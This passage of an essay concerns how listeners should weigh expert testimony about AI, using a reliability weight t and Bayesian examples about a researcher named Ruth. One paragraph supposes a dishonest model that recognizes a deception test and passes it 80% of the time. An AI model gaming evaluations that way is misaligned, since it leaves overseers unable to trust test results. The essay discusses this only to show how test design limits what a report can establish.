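Levy concludes that people can use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust they already have to new people and claims. This is a serious objection when a novice has to choose between two experts on the same question. Judging whether Ruth's record covers her claim is easier. A listener can ask which predictions she got right and check whether the new one is about the same subject. He doesn't need to understand neural networks to see that a forecast of a model's loss and a promise that the model will be honest are about different things.

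### Can anyone measure t?

A listener can know that the subjects differ without knowing how much skill carries over from one to the other, and Levy counts that among the questions that need an expert. The value of t may seem to be just a guess.

Researchers could measure the transfer weight, t, for claims about the behavior of existing models. On yes-or-no questions where half the answers are yes, a speaker with weight t will be right 50 + 45t percent of the time, so someone who gets 59% right has a t of about 0.2. With 400 independent questions, the margin of error would put t between roughly 0.1 and 0.3.

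Reasonable people will discount the same claim by different amounts. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024), a paper on how to weigh the opinions of forensic experts, gives the example of a machine that tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads and three tails. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair will still give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. Someone who began by thinking every degree of bias equally likely will say 60%. Both have reasoned correctly from different starting points, and the paper concludes that no piece of information has a single correct weight.

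When t is low, its exact value makes little difference. If a listener starts at 10%, a researcher with a t of 0.1 moves him to 12% and one with a t of 0.3 moves him to 16%, only four percentage points higher. The exact value matters much more near the top of the scale, where raising t from 0.8 to 1 raises the listener's new probability from 41% to 68%. But a t that high would need a long record on very similar questions, and that record would also make it possible to measure t properly.

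The greater danger is choosing t by the wrong method. Merdes and colleagues contrast two ways to estimate a source's reliability. A listener can compare the source's past predictions with what happened, or judge how well its reports fit what he already believes. People often have to use the second method because they don't know the outcomes. This isn't irrational, since a stranger who says something absurd has given us a reason to doubt him.

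When people judge a speaker's reliability by how plausible they find her claims, their trust on disputed questions depends on the opinions they already hold. Suppose two listeners both start by rating Ruth's reliability, t, at 0.2, and she then says that advanced AI will be very hard to control. One listener already gave this a 90% chance, and the other gave it 10%. By the rules of probability, the first should raise t to 0.30 and the second should lower it to about 0.07. Their estimates of her reliability then differ by a factor of more than four, though neither has learned whether she was right. If they use these new values to judge her next claim, they will disagree about it more than they need to.

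Merdes et al. find a further problem with updating both belief and trust in this way after each report. The listener's final opinion can depend on the order in which he heard the reports, which is hard to justify. He can avoid both problems by setting t from forecasts that have already been settled and changing it only when another forecast is settled.

### Weighing reasons instead of speakers

A listener who can judge a claim about alignment by the reasons for it should do so, and some people will object that attention to speakers is a distraction from that. But Levy points out that settling a dispute between experts takes a large part of their expertise, even if it takes less than answering the question from scratch. Most people can't acquire that much expertise in more than a few subjects, and a legislator who has to vote next week may not have time to acquire it in even one.

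Listeners can take someone's word for part of a claim and check the rest. Merdes and colleagues compare a doctor who tells a patient that he has a disease with one who tells him that his blood test shows a high level of a marker for it. The patient has to trust the second doctor to report the result accurately, but he can ask somebody else what it means. In Bovens and Hartmann's original model, a scientist's instrument likewise reports on a consequence of a hypothesis rather than on the hypothesis itself.

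Suppose Ruth reports that the model passed a test for deception. An honest model would pass the test 90% of the time and a dishonest one 30% of the time. Reporting a result correctly is much easier than predicting how a model will tend to behave, so the listener might give her report a t of 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.4, and his probability that the model is honest should rise from 50% to 71%. If she had only assured him that the model was honest, and he had given that assurance a t of 0.2, his probability would have risen to 59%.

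That improvement depends on the test. If a dishonest model can often recognize the test and passes it 80% of the time, Ruth's report raises the probability that the model is honest only to 53%, even though she is as trustworthy as before. The listener would then learn more from an argument about whether models can recognize the test than from Ruth's career.

He also must not count the same evidence twice. If Ruth's only reason for believing the model is honest is that it passed the test, he shouldn't raise his probability once for the result and again because an expert drew the obvious conclusion from it. He can give her opinion some extra weight if it also rests on evidence he hasn't seen, such as months of working with the model, but he still needs a value for t for that part.
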